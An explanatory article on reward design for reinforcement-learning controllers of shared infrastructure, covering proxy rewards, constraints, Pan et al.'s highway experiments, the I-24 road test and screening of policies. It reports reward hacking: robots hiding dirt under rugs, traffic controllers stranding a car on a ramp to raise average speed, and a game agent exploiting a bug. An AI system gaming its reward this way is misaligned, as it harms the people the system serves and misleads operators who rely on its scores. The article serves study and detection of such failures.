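# Reinforcement learning controllers for shared infrastructure and misspecified proxy rewards

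## Learned controllers, reward functions and proxies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for each one. Over many trials, usually in a simulator, a training algorithm adjusts the program to increase its total score. Researchers and companies have used or tested the method on shared infrastructure, including roads, cooling plants, power grids, network links and computing clusters. The trained program serves as the controller, which reads the sensors and sets the infrastructure's equipment, signals or rates. The operator is the person or organisation responsible for the infrastructure and for what the controller does to it.

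Most of the difficulty lies in defining the reward. The operator of a cooling plant wants low energy use, tolerable temperatures and machines that last, and somebody has to express these goals as a formula before training can start. Training then adjusts the controller to increase the formula's value, so anything the formula omits or counts wrongly has no reliable influence on how the controller behaves.

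### Rules and weights

A conventional controller consists of written rules. A simple thermostat, for example, starts cooling when the room rises above 24 degrees and stops when it falls below 22. The controls of a large plant contain many more rules, including timers and priorities, and these can interact in ways that nobody planned, so the system can be hard to predict. But an engineer can still find the rule that started a second machine at three in the afternoon and change it.

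A learned controller usually replaces the rules with a neural network, a series of simple arithmetic steps whose behaviour depends on numerical weights. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a very small one, which controls a simulated robot that cleans a floor of 25 squares. The network takes in 126 numbers that describe the floor and the robot, passes them through two layers of 128 units, and puts out six numbers, one for each action the robot can take. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the results, so the network has roughly 33,000 weights even for this simple task. An engineer can read the weights but will learn almost nothing from them, because no single weight corresponds to a decision such as going back to the bin. The engineer can also test the network on chosen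 inputs, but this shows only how it behaves on those inputs.

### States, actions and return

The standard model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, for instance a set of temperatures, flows and pump settings, and the controller takes an action $a_t$, which helps determine the next state. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state; a randomised (or stochastic) policy gives each action a probability. The reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each step. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define as a sum over all time steps. Written out term by term,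 it is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\,\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over everything that chance affects (the weather, the demand, any randomness in the policy itself) when the policy $\pi$ controls the system. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If a controller acts every five minutes with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one day away is 288 steps away and counts for about a twentieth of the same reward now, since $0.99^{288}$ is about 0.055. A reward one week away counts for practically nothing. If a way of running a pump ruins it after a season, the loss will barely lower the return, even when the reward function includes a term for broken pumps.

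There is a second way to write the return, and several results depend on it. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ records how often a policy brings the system into each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted in the same way. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it to express the return, after multiplying by $1-\gamma$ to keep the scale fixed, as

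$$(1-\gamma)\,J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

The return is the sum of the rewards for each thing the policy does, weighted by how often the policy does it, so it is linear in the occupancy measure.

### Weighted sums and constraints

Operators nearly always have several aims, but the formula above takes only one number per step. The most common solution is a weighted sum, in which the designer scores each aim, multiplies each score by a weight for its importance, and adds the results.

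Suppose a cooling plant has two settings. Setting A uses 100 kWh a day and keeps the temperature within its limit. Setting B uses 90 kWh a day, but the temperature is over the limit for 2 minutes. If the designer counts each minute over the limit as $w$ kWh, A's total penalty is 100 and B's is $90 + 2w$. B has the lower penalty when $w$ is below 5, A does when $w$ is above 5, and they tie at 5. The value of $w$ expresses how much discomfort or risk is worth a given saving, which the physics of the plant doesn't determine. Whoever sets it makes a policy decision, possibly without noticing.

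Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that this gives engineers a decision that belongs to the people with authority over the system. They describe the usual workflow as half blind. The designer guesses the weights, trains a policy, looks at the behaviour, then adjusts the weights and repeats until the behaviour seems acceptable, without ever seeing the compromises that other weights would have produced. Weights are also clumsy controls, since doubling the weight on an aim need not double what the system achieves on it. In the cooling example, the behaviour stays the same as $w$ moves from 1 to 4 but changes completely between 4.9 and 5.1.

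The alternative is to keep one aim as the reward and turn the others into constraints, which are limits the controller must respect. Training then maximises $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le d$, where $J_c$ is the expected discounted total of some cost $c$ and $d$ is the limit. If the limit is zero minutes over temperature, the plant must run setting A, but if it is two minutes, the plant can run B. Somebody still has to choose $d$, but because it is a number of minutes, a building manager can argue about it beforehand and measure afterwards whether the plant stayed within it.

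Weights and limits are closely related, because many training methods enforce a limit by adjusting a weight. They subtract $\lambda c$ from the reward at each step, raise the multiplier $\lambda$ while the policy breaks the limit, and lower it when there is slack. Kushwaha and colleagues write that the multiplier can be read as the "price" of a violation. Suppose the operator of the cooling plant allows an average of one minute over the limit per day. The best mixture of A and B runs each on half of the days, which averages one minute and 95 kWh per day. The multiplier that supports this mixture is 5 kWh per minute, the value at which A and B tie. An operator who sets a limit therefore chooses the minutes and leaves the weight to be found in training, rather than choosing a weight and learning the minutes afterwards.

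A limit that applies only on average can allow long violations. A policy allowed to exceed a limit for an average of one minute per day could do so for a full hour on one day in sixty. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish limits on expected cost from limits that must hold at every step, such as a maximum torque on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can permanently damage the hardware. These stricter limits are hard to learn by trial and error, and engineers often enforce them with a separate filter that replaces any unsafe action before it reaches the equipment.

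Laidlaw and colleagues remark that constraints only shift the difficulty from specifying a reward to specifying limits. That is fair, but constraints can still be worthwhile for infrastructure because equipment ratings and contracts already specify many limits. Constraints do not protect against harms that nobody thought to limit.

Weighted sums have another weakness, but only under a certain condition. Suppose the cooling plant also has a setting C, which uses 96 kWh and exceeds the limit for 1 minute.

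| Setting | Energy (kWh) | Minutes over limit | Cost at 3 kWh per minute | Cost at 5 | Cost at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 90 | 2 | 96 | 100 | 104 |
| C | 96 | 1 | 99 | 101 | 103 |

C is Pareto optimal, meaning that no available policy does better on one aim without doing worse on another. A uses more energy than C, and B spends longer over the limit. Yet no weight selects C, because its weighted sum is lower than A's only when $w$ is below 4 and lower than B's only when $w$ is above 6. As $w$ increases, the policy with the lowest weighted sum changes directly from B to A.

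The condition is that the plant must run one setting every day. If it may alternate at random between A and B, using each half the time, it averages 95 kWh with one minute over, which beats C outright. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove the general result that weighted sums with all weights positive reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be randomised, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends the weighted sum on the same ground, that the set of achievable outcomes is convex, meaning any blend of two achievable outcomes is also achievable. Without randomisation, the problem also appears in experiments. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained a learner on a game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure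 against the number of steps to reach it. The eleven pairs of weights they tried did not recover the full set of efficient routes.

Whether randomising is acceptable depends on the system. Hayes and colleagues note that patients would probably object if their doctor picked between medicines at random. Tenants may not care about the average if their meeting falls on the hot day. Even where randomising is acceptable, Qiu and colleagues point out that when the weight makes A and B tie, every mixture of the two scores the same, so the operator cannot use the weight to select the mixture they want. They can select it by setting a limit in minutes instead.

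### Proxy rewards and how they fail

The true reward is what the operator wants, written as a reward function. The examples so far have assumed that the designer can measure all of it, but in practice nobody can. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) explain in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers therefore use a proxy reward, a function that is easier to measure or optimise. Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true reward.

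Osei's cleaning robot is a small example of the mechanism. The floor has four patches of dirt and a bin, and the robot can either carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The true reward counts the patches that reach the bin, while the proxy counts the squares that a cheap sensor does not register as dirty, up to a maximum of 24. Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The proxy barely distinguished them. The policy that always covered the dirt scored 24.0 with nothing in the bin, and the one that always delivered it scored 23.9 with an average of 3.6 patches in the bin. A network then trained on the proxy ended with a proxy score of 23 and an empty bin.

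Osei then penalised covering dirt and picking it up without delivering it, and added demonstrations of proper cleaning to the training data. The new policy had the same sensor score, used no rugs and delivered two of the four patches. It ended its run holding a third patch, which Osei's cost measure counts as a violation. The fix was tested on one fixed layout of a toy problem, and it relied on knowing in advance how the robot could score well without cleaning properly. Operators of real equipment seldom have a list of the ways a controller could do this.

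Pan and colleagues sort misspecified proxies into three kinds.

- **Misweighting:** the proxy counts the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. A courier firm pays its drivers for speed and deducts a few pence for each broken parcel.
- **Ontological misspecification:** the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same aim. A call centre wants to solve customers' problems quickly and rewards short calls, which staff can also achieve by hanging up.
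- **Scope misspecification:** the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A town pays a contractor for clean streets and inspects only the high street.

The boundaries between these categories are not always sharp. In experiments covering traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game, Pan and colleagues classed a proxy that ignored the political cost of restrictions as ontological, though it could equally be described as giving that cost a weight of zero. The categories are still useful because each error needs a different fix. A wrong weight calls for a decision about priorities, a wrong quantity for a different measurement, and a wrong scope for more sensors or a longer horizon.

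It would be convenient to have a proxy that is imperfect but safe, one whose improvement could never make matters worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for the conditions under which one exists. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ is ranked in opposite orders, so that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

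The proxy and the true reward function are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. Under this definition, the proxy may rank two policies equally even when the true reward function does not.

Their example is a household robot that chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the true reward is 1 for each room, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy has a lower true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Small changes in the true reward can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. If the kitchen's true reward is 3, the proxy is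 hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, which has the higher true reward.

The general theorem is much more restrictive. Skalse and colleagues consider systems with finitely many states and actions, and all stationary policies, meaning deterministic or randomised policies that depend only on the current state. Over that set, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one is trivial and gives every policy the same value. No useful proxy can therefore rank policies differently from the true reward and still be safe. This follows because the return is linear in the occupancy measure. Each reward function has a single uphill direction in the space of occupancy measures, and unless two such directions coincide, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. Randomised policies make such steps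 possible. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the best on the proxy are considered, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

The result is different for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite system. If at least two policies in the set differ in their occupancy measures, every reward function has a non-trivial partner that ranks policies differently but is still unhackable. The three-room robot, with its eight possible choices of rooms, is an example. Randomisation lets a weighted sum reach every efficient compromise, but it also removes every safe proxy except those that agree with the true reward on the whole ranking.

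This definition of hackability is strict, because a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either policy or the difference is tiny. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. The theorem also does not cover continuous states, which real plants and roads have. It does show that finding a proxy sensible on inspection cannot establish that optimising it is safe. Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the policies, limiting the optimisation, or using the reward to produce a candidate policy that people validate before deployment. Laidlaw and colleagues have since proposed a looser definition based on whether the proxy and true reward correlate under a base policy, a known and acceptable way of running the system.

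### What sharing adds

Shared infrastructure serves people who want incompatible things from it. Hayes and colleagues describe a lake with a dam at its outlet. Farmers downstream want the operator to store water through winter and spring for the irrigation season. People on the shore want the level kept within a range that avoids floods, and a high lake in spring makes flooding more likely. Power generation and navigation add further demands. These groups would not all agree on one true reward, so the operator's goal has to be negotiated. Hayes and colleagues propose using training to produce a set of policies with different compromises, from which a council or government can choose. If priorities change, the operator can switch to another policy in the set instead of training a new one.

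Sharing infrastructure also makes scope errors more tempting, because the people harmed may be far from the sensors. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that measures speeds only on highways because measuring them everywhere is too expensive. Traffic moves to local streets and the highway figures improve, but the reward doesn't account for the residents of those streets.

Even when everyone's outcomes are measured, a reward that sums or averages them can hide who loses, because one person's gain cancels another's loss. For example, a new cooling schedule for a building with a hundred rooms might bring ninety rooms one degree closer to their target temperature and push ten rooms six degrees further away. The average would improve by 0.3 degrees despite the harm to those ten rooms. A designer could reward the worst room instead of the average, but fairness over a month or a year depends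 on who has already suffered. A reward that scores each step separately doesn't account for that history unless the designer builds it into the state. Hayes and colleagues accordingly include fair outcomes among the aims that a single reward may be unable to express.

### Monitoring and audit

People who cannot read a controller line by line can still monitor or audit it. Monitoring takes place while the controller runs. It compares temperatures, queues or voltages with their limits, or the controller's actions with those of a base policy, and it must be fast enough for somebody to step in. An audit examines the controller's design, records and behaviour at a chosen time. An auditor can ask who set the weights, what the sensors leave out and which groups of users did worse, and can test the policy on situations that have not yet occurred.

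How well an operator can explain a controller's decision depends on what the operator records. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking why a robot broke a vase. If the robot's aims were combined into a single score, the explanation is that swerving would have lowered the expected value by 3.451. Separate scores for each aim would show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. A person can then dispute either that estimate or the priority given to avoiding the dog over saving the vase. Separate records are easy to keep if the operator asks for them before training.

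Monitoring only the proxy misses failures that the proxy doesn't detect. On Osei's floor, an alarm tied to the dirt sensor would not have gone off at any point in the run that scored 23 out of 24, so somebody had to look in the bin to find the problem.

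## A simulated highway merge rewarded for average speed

A proxy reward can fail even when every sensor works and the measured quantity sounds like the goal. Pan and colleagues trained controllers for a few cars on a simulated highway, rewarding high average speed with the aim of shortening journeys. Controllers with small neural networks merged their cars from a ramp into the traffic. Controllers with larger networks raised the average speed by stopping their cars on the ramp and leaving them there.

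### The road and its drivers

The experiment ran in Flow, a software package that connects reinforcement learning to SUMO, a simulator that moves each car on a road separately. A ramp joins a straight highway, and cars on the ramp have to find a place in the traffic. Most of the cars stand in for human drivers and follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula widely used in traffic research. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, adapted the same model for the simulations behind a real road test. In slightly different symbols, it sets a car's acceleration to

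$$\dot v = A\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{\max(0,\,v\,\Delta v)}{2\sqrt{AB}}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and $s$ is the gap to the car ahead. $A$ is the strongest acceleration, $B$ is a comfortable rate of braking, and $\delta$ sets how the acceleration tapers off as the car nears $v_0$. The driver's desired gap $s^*$ consists of a minimum spacing $s_0$, the distance the car covers in $T$ seconds, and an extra margin when the car is closing on the one ahead at a rate $\Delta v$.

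When no car is nearby, the last term in the bracket is close to zero and the car accelerates towards $v_0$. When the gap is smaller than $s^*$, the bracket is negative and the car brakes. Merging can therefore slow the cars already on the highway. A car that merges into a gap of 40 metres might leave 15 metres for the driver behind, who brakes and forces the next driver to brake too.

The learned controller drives the remaining cars. It sets each car's acceleration using only the positions and speeds of that car and the cars immediately in front of and behind it.

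Pan and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method. PPO runs the current policy for a while, estimates which actions led to a higher return than expected, and makes those actions more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. It uses two networks, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that estimates the return. Pan and colleagues always made the two networks the same size.

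The researchers also wrote a true reward, which they used only to grade the policies. It penalises long commutes and, because of emissions, hard acceleration. For the merge, the proxy used the cars' mean velocity instead of commute time, which is an ontological misspecification.

When the reward was average speed, the smaller policies merged the controlled cars into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. The larger policies kept the controlled cars from merging at all. This raised the average speed because cars on the straight road greatly outnumber those on the ramp. However, the average commute became much longer because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

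### How stopping a car raises the average

Suppose there are ten cars, one of them on the ramp (the numbers here are illustrative and do not come from the experiment). If the car on the ramp merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25, and the average across all ten is 22.5, so a controller rewarded for average speed scores higher when the car stops.

| | The car merges | The car stops |
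|---|---|---|
| Speeds | Ten cars at 20 m/s | Nine at 25 m/s, one at 0 |
| Mean speed | 20 m/s | 22.5 m/s |
| Mean time over 1,000 m | 50 s | 63 s |

The mean speed after the stop is $(9 \times 25 + 0)/10 = 22.5$, so the proxy rises. The nine moving cars take 40 seconds each, and the stopped car is assigned 270 seconds in the table, so the mean travel time is $(9 \times 40 + 270)/10 = 63$ seconds.

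If $n$ cars are travelling at speed $v$, stopping one of them raises the mean speed if the others then exceed $vn/(n-1)$. When $v$ is 20 metres per second, that threshold is 22.2 metres per second for ten cars and only 20.4 for fifty. On a busier highway, the other drivers therefore need to gain less speed for the mean to rise when one person is stranded.

The two measures diverge because a stopped car can lower the mean speed by at most its own share, 2 metres per second here, while its travel time keeps growing for as long as it waits.

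Rewarding travel time instead would help, but the designer would have to count unfinished trips carefully. In this example, stopping worsens the mean time only if the stopped car is counted as taking more than 140 seconds, so stopping would still score better in a simulation that ended after two minutes and counted only those two minutes. A designer who averaged only the completed trips would leave out the stranded car and get 40 seconds, which looks better than the 50 for merging. For somebody checking the controller from outside, the longest wait on the ramp is probably the most useful number, because it is easy to log and they can see that it is too high without understanding the network.

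### Larger networks and sudden changes

Pan and colleagues repeated the training with wider and deeper networks, varying the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. They tested four highway proxies against the same true reward. Besides the merge, they used a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then one, with up to four controlled cars and 10 to 20 simulated human drivers.

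| Proxy reward | Kind of error | Does the true reward fall as networks grow? | Is the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Uses velocity in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Measures velocity only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

Across all four environments, five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. One of these sudden drops was in the epidemic simulation, where larger policy networks imposed social distancing much earlier than smaller ones did. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the proxy left out the political damage from imposing restrictions before people could see a reason for them.

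Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions, after the abrupt changes of state in physics. Once the network passes a certain size, the policy's behavior changes in kind and the true reward drops sharply. A team that tested only small networks on the merge to save money would see acceptable driving each time, and could not predict the policy that parks on the ramp by extrapolating from those results.

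It isn't obvious why network size should matter here. A network with almost no hidden units could output "brake" in every situation, so small networks can probably express the policy. Training may tend not to find it, or the policy may depend on stopping at the right place and time, which takes a finer reading of the surrounding cars.

Larger networks do not always make more capable controllers, so Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways, each in a single environment.

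- **Finer actions**, in the traffic environment. They rounded the controller's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step and then made the step smaller, with the network size fixed. The proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.
- **Longer training**, in the video game Riverraid, where the player flies a plane over a river. The true reward favoured staying alive and moving smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Both rewards rose together at first, and then further training lowered the true one.
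- **Better observations**, in the epidemic simulation. They raised the share of the population that receives random tests, which gave the controller a more accurate picture of infections. The proxy reward showed no clear trend, and the true reward tended to fall slightly.

Longer training supports the general claim most clearly, because the proxy reward kept rising as the true reward fell. Finer actions or better observations did not increase the proxy reward. In those cases, the controller seems to have moved to policies with about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward, which is different from giving up true reward to gain proxy reward.

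With some proxies, more capable agents did not do worse on the true reward. In a second Riverraid task, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's normal score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some policies also exploited a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level, where it can survive indefinitely without firing. Whether more capability raises or lowers the true reward depends on which policies score best under the proxy, and an operator usually doesn't know that in advance.

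Pan and colleagues checked whether the proxies were simply bad ones by measuring the correlation between proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of each of two policies, one from the first hundredth of training and the one with the highest proxy score. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, although lower after training, and reward hacking occurred anyway. The merge rewarded for velocity was the one exception, with a negative correlation. The parked car is therefore a vivid example of reward hacking, but comparing average speeds with commute times over a few dozen runs could have exposed the flaw in its proxy. The other cases are more worrying for an operator, because comparing the proxy with the true reward would have been reassuring.

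Pan and colleagues built the proxies themselves, so five failures out of nine is weak evidence of how often proxies fail in practice. They also chose the true rewards, and some are debatable. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, so a policy that kept patients safer with more insulin counted as misaligned. That is reasonable for a patient who struggles to pay, but many others would prefer the safer policy.

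The number of policies is also small. Pan and colleagues' test set of traffic policies with clearly acceptable or clearly problematic results had between 10 and 23 policies for each proxy, labelled by one of the authors. A threshold located with so few networks is only approximate. The experiments were also run entirely in simulation, which leaves out some ways drivers would respond to a car parked on the ramp, such as honking or calling the police.

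### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 the CIRCLES Consortium, a group of universities and carmakers, put 100 specially equipped cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to smooth out stop-and-go waves, also known as phantom jams. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe the learned controllers used in the test, which they call the largest of its kind as of 2023. A stop-and-go wave forms when one driver brakes a little and the next brakes harder, and it travels backwards along the road without any accident or obstacle. The repeated braking and accelerating wastes fuel. A car that leaves a larger gap and keeps a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave for everybody behind it.

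The reward for such a car has to avoid much the same trap as the merge. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for a version that sets the car's acceleration directly. At each step the reward is

$$r_t = -c_1\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E^i_t \;-\; c_2\,a_t^2 \;-\; c_3\,G_t \;-\; c_4\,\frac{h_t}{v_t}.$$

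$E^i_t$ is the rate at which car $i$ uses fuel, and the sum covers the controlled car and the 24 simulated human drivers behind it. The reward is therefore higher when the controlled car's driving lets the others brake less. The second term penalises the square of the controlled car's acceleration $a_t$, both for comfort and as another proxy for fuel use. $G_t$ is 1 when the gap to the car ahead is outside a permitted range and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises the time gap, which is the distance $h_t$ to the car ahead divided by the controlled car's speed $v_t$. It applies only when $h_t$ is over 10 metres and $v_t$ is over 1 metre per second.

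Lichtlé and colleagues explain that a car could minimise fuel and acceleration by stopping or by keeping an unreasonably large or small gap. A stationary car burns little fuel per second, as do the cars queued behind it, and the fuel and acceleration terms do not depend on distance travelled. The time-gap penalty cannot prevent stopping because it switches off at very low speed. The penalty on the permitted range has to discourage it instead, and applies once the car ahead has driven far enough away.

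The weights are $c_1 = 0.06$, $c_2 = 0.02$, $c_3 = 0.6$ and $c_4 = 0.005$. Leaving the permitted range incurs a penalty of 0.6 per step, more than three times the 0.18 for the controller's hardest braking, 3 metres per second squared. Within the range, the penalties are mild. Letting the time gap grow from two seconds to five adds 0.015 per step to the penalty, about as much as accelerating at 0.87 metres per second squared. Lichtlé and colleagues found the weights by grid search, so nobody had to decide explicitly how many seconds of extra gap a given fuel saving was worth.

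They also limit what the policy can do, whatever its reward. If a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the time to collision falls to six seconds, a failsafe overrides the network and brakes at the maximum rate. With both cars at 30 metres per second, this enforces a gap of at least 30 metres. A second rule accelerates the car when the gap exceeds the larger of 120 metres and the distance the car covers in six seconds. If the policy stopped the car on the highway, this rule would move it again once the car ahead was more than 120 metres away. Both rules are short enough for an engineer to check without examining the network. Lichtlé and colleagues add another explicit safety layer when they run the controller on a real car.

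In simulation, the controller followed speed recordings from real drives on Interstate 24. The simulated drivers behind it were set so that traffic waves grew at speeds below 18 metres per second. Lichtlé and colleagues judged the result by miles per gallon across all the cars, which would be very low in a stationary queue. When 4% of the cars used the controller and other cars could change lanes, mileage improved by 6 to 9% on five of the six test recordings. On the recording with the most pronounced waves, it improved by 15.4%, which means about 13% less fuel per mile.

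On that last recording, traffic flow fell by 5%. Lichtlé and colleagues found that allowing larger gaps saved more fuel but usually reduced flow. The reward has no term for flow, so the designer largely sets the balance between the two by choosing the maximum gap. Lower flow hurts drivers further back, who are not among the 25 cars in the reward.

### What the road test measured

Most of the cars on the highway ran a different controller. According to Lee and colleagues, 97 of the 100 were Nissan Rogues, which did not accept acceleration commands from the added computer. Their controller instead changed the target speed of the car's adaptive cruise control by imitating button presses. The manufacturer's system still kept the distance to the car ahead, so the learned policy had less room to do harm but also less precise control. A central server suggested speeds for each stretch of road, based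 on reports from the test cars and on commercial traffic data that arrived about three minutes late.

Lee and colleagues chose among the candidate controllers by simulating them in three kinds of traffic and recording fuel economy, throughput and average speed separately. In stop-and-go waves, they looked for better fuel economy with no loss on the other two measures. At a bottleneck they looked for better throughput, and in free-flowing traffic they wanted no measure to get worse. They chose a controller called HybridRL for the Rogues. A policy that saved fuel by holding up traffic would have shown a loss in throughput or average speed, whatever its training reward.

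The planners first considered sending all the cars around a single loop, but they worked out that this would probably overload an exit ramp and back traffic up onto the highway. They split the fleet between two partly overlapping routes instead. The reward had no term for this problem, and training could not have revealed it because the simulator used to train the policies had one lane and no exits.

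On the test days, 276 cameras on roadside poles tracked every vehicle along four miles of the highway, and Lee and colleagues estimated fuel use from the vehicles' movements. More than 150 hired drivers took turns in the cars and switched the controllers on in their assigned lanes. The controllers were active 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to drivers growing more comfortable with the automation and to a more reliable supply of traffic information.

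The results are suggestive at best. *CIRCLES*, the project's summary for the US Department of Energy, estimates that the test cars made up roughly 2% or more of the local traffic, about half the smaller share in the simulations. Lee and colleagues did not expect so few cars to remove the waves, and the waves remained. They point to one wave on 16 November that weakened as two cars with active controllers passed through it, grew as four cars with inactive controllers passed through, and weakened again behind several active ones. They also note a patch of high fuel use that morning where all the controllers were off, and no patch of similar size the next day. But that patch overlaps a hill where cars burn more fuel anyway, and traffic on the two mornings differed in many ways besides the controllers. Their results include no figure for the fuel saved across the road.

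The test was also not designed to show whether a more capable controller would have found a way to exploit its reward. It did not compare networks of different sizes, and the cruise control and the drivers would have blocked many of the policies that a larger network might find.

The clearest measurement from the same project comes from a controller that used hand-written formulas rather than learning. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes running it in a single Toyota RAV4 on the open highway. The variance of traffic speed was 50% lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car than in front of it. The effect was strongest within the first 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations began to return about 600 metres behind the car.

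## Detecting and correcting the wrong reward in the highway simulation

An operator usually cannot train a controller on the true reward, because the measurements come late or cover only some of the users. For example, a road authority might survey commute times once a year, while its speed sensors report every few seconds. Researchers have tested three remedies on the simulated merge, where controllers rewarded for average speed parked their cars on the ramp. The operator can screen finished policies for odd behaviour, penalise a policy during training for straying from familiar behaviour, or correct the reward by asking people to compare recorded runs. All three need a base policy to compare the new one with.

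### Screening finished policies

Pan and colleagues built a screening test called Polynomaly. A detector receives a base policy, called the trusted policy, and must judge without access to the true reward whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. The trusted policies were small or medium-sized networks, because networks of that size had driven acceptably. For the speed proxy, the trusted policy had a single hidden layer of four units.

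The researchers needed the true reward to label the traffic policies for the test. They averaged it over five runs of each policy, labelled each policy by comparing its average with the others, and left out the ambiguous cases. This makes the test easier than real screening, where an operator would also have to decide about borderline policies.

Their detectors compare actions. Every ten steps of a 270-step run, the detector takes the situation that the unknown policy has reached and works out two probability distributions over accelerations. $P$ is the unknown policy's distribution, and $Q$ is what the base policy would have done in the same place. One measure of the distance between them is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

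$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(P/M)$ over actions drawn from $P$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the two policies would act identically and reaches its maximum when their likely actions don't overlap. A second measure, the Hellinger distance, compares the square roots of the probabilities and behaves similarly. The policy's final score is either the mean or the range (largest minus smallest) of these distances over its runs.

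Pan and colleagues grade each detector by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher distance score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. The bottleneck task had nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 27 pairs. The mean Jensen-Shannon distance had an AUROC of 88.9% on this task, equivalent to ordering 24 of the 27 pairs correctly.

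| Traffic task | Problematic policies | Acceptable policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 9 | 3 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Merge, misweighting | 7 | 3 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 9 | 7 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 7 | 16 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |

The higher figures are weak evidence that the detectors work well. The bottleneck task has only three acceptable policies, so a different score for one of them could move the AUROC by up to 0.33. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies it catches. All three detectors reached 0.824 on the misweighted merge, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

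On the speed proxy, the mean Jensen-Shannon distance performed close to guessing, which is surprising because anyone watching the simulation would notice the parked cars at once. A possible explanation is that the 16 acceptable policies also drove differently from the four-unit base policy, braking a little earlier or accelerating harder. A mean distance includes these harmless differences.

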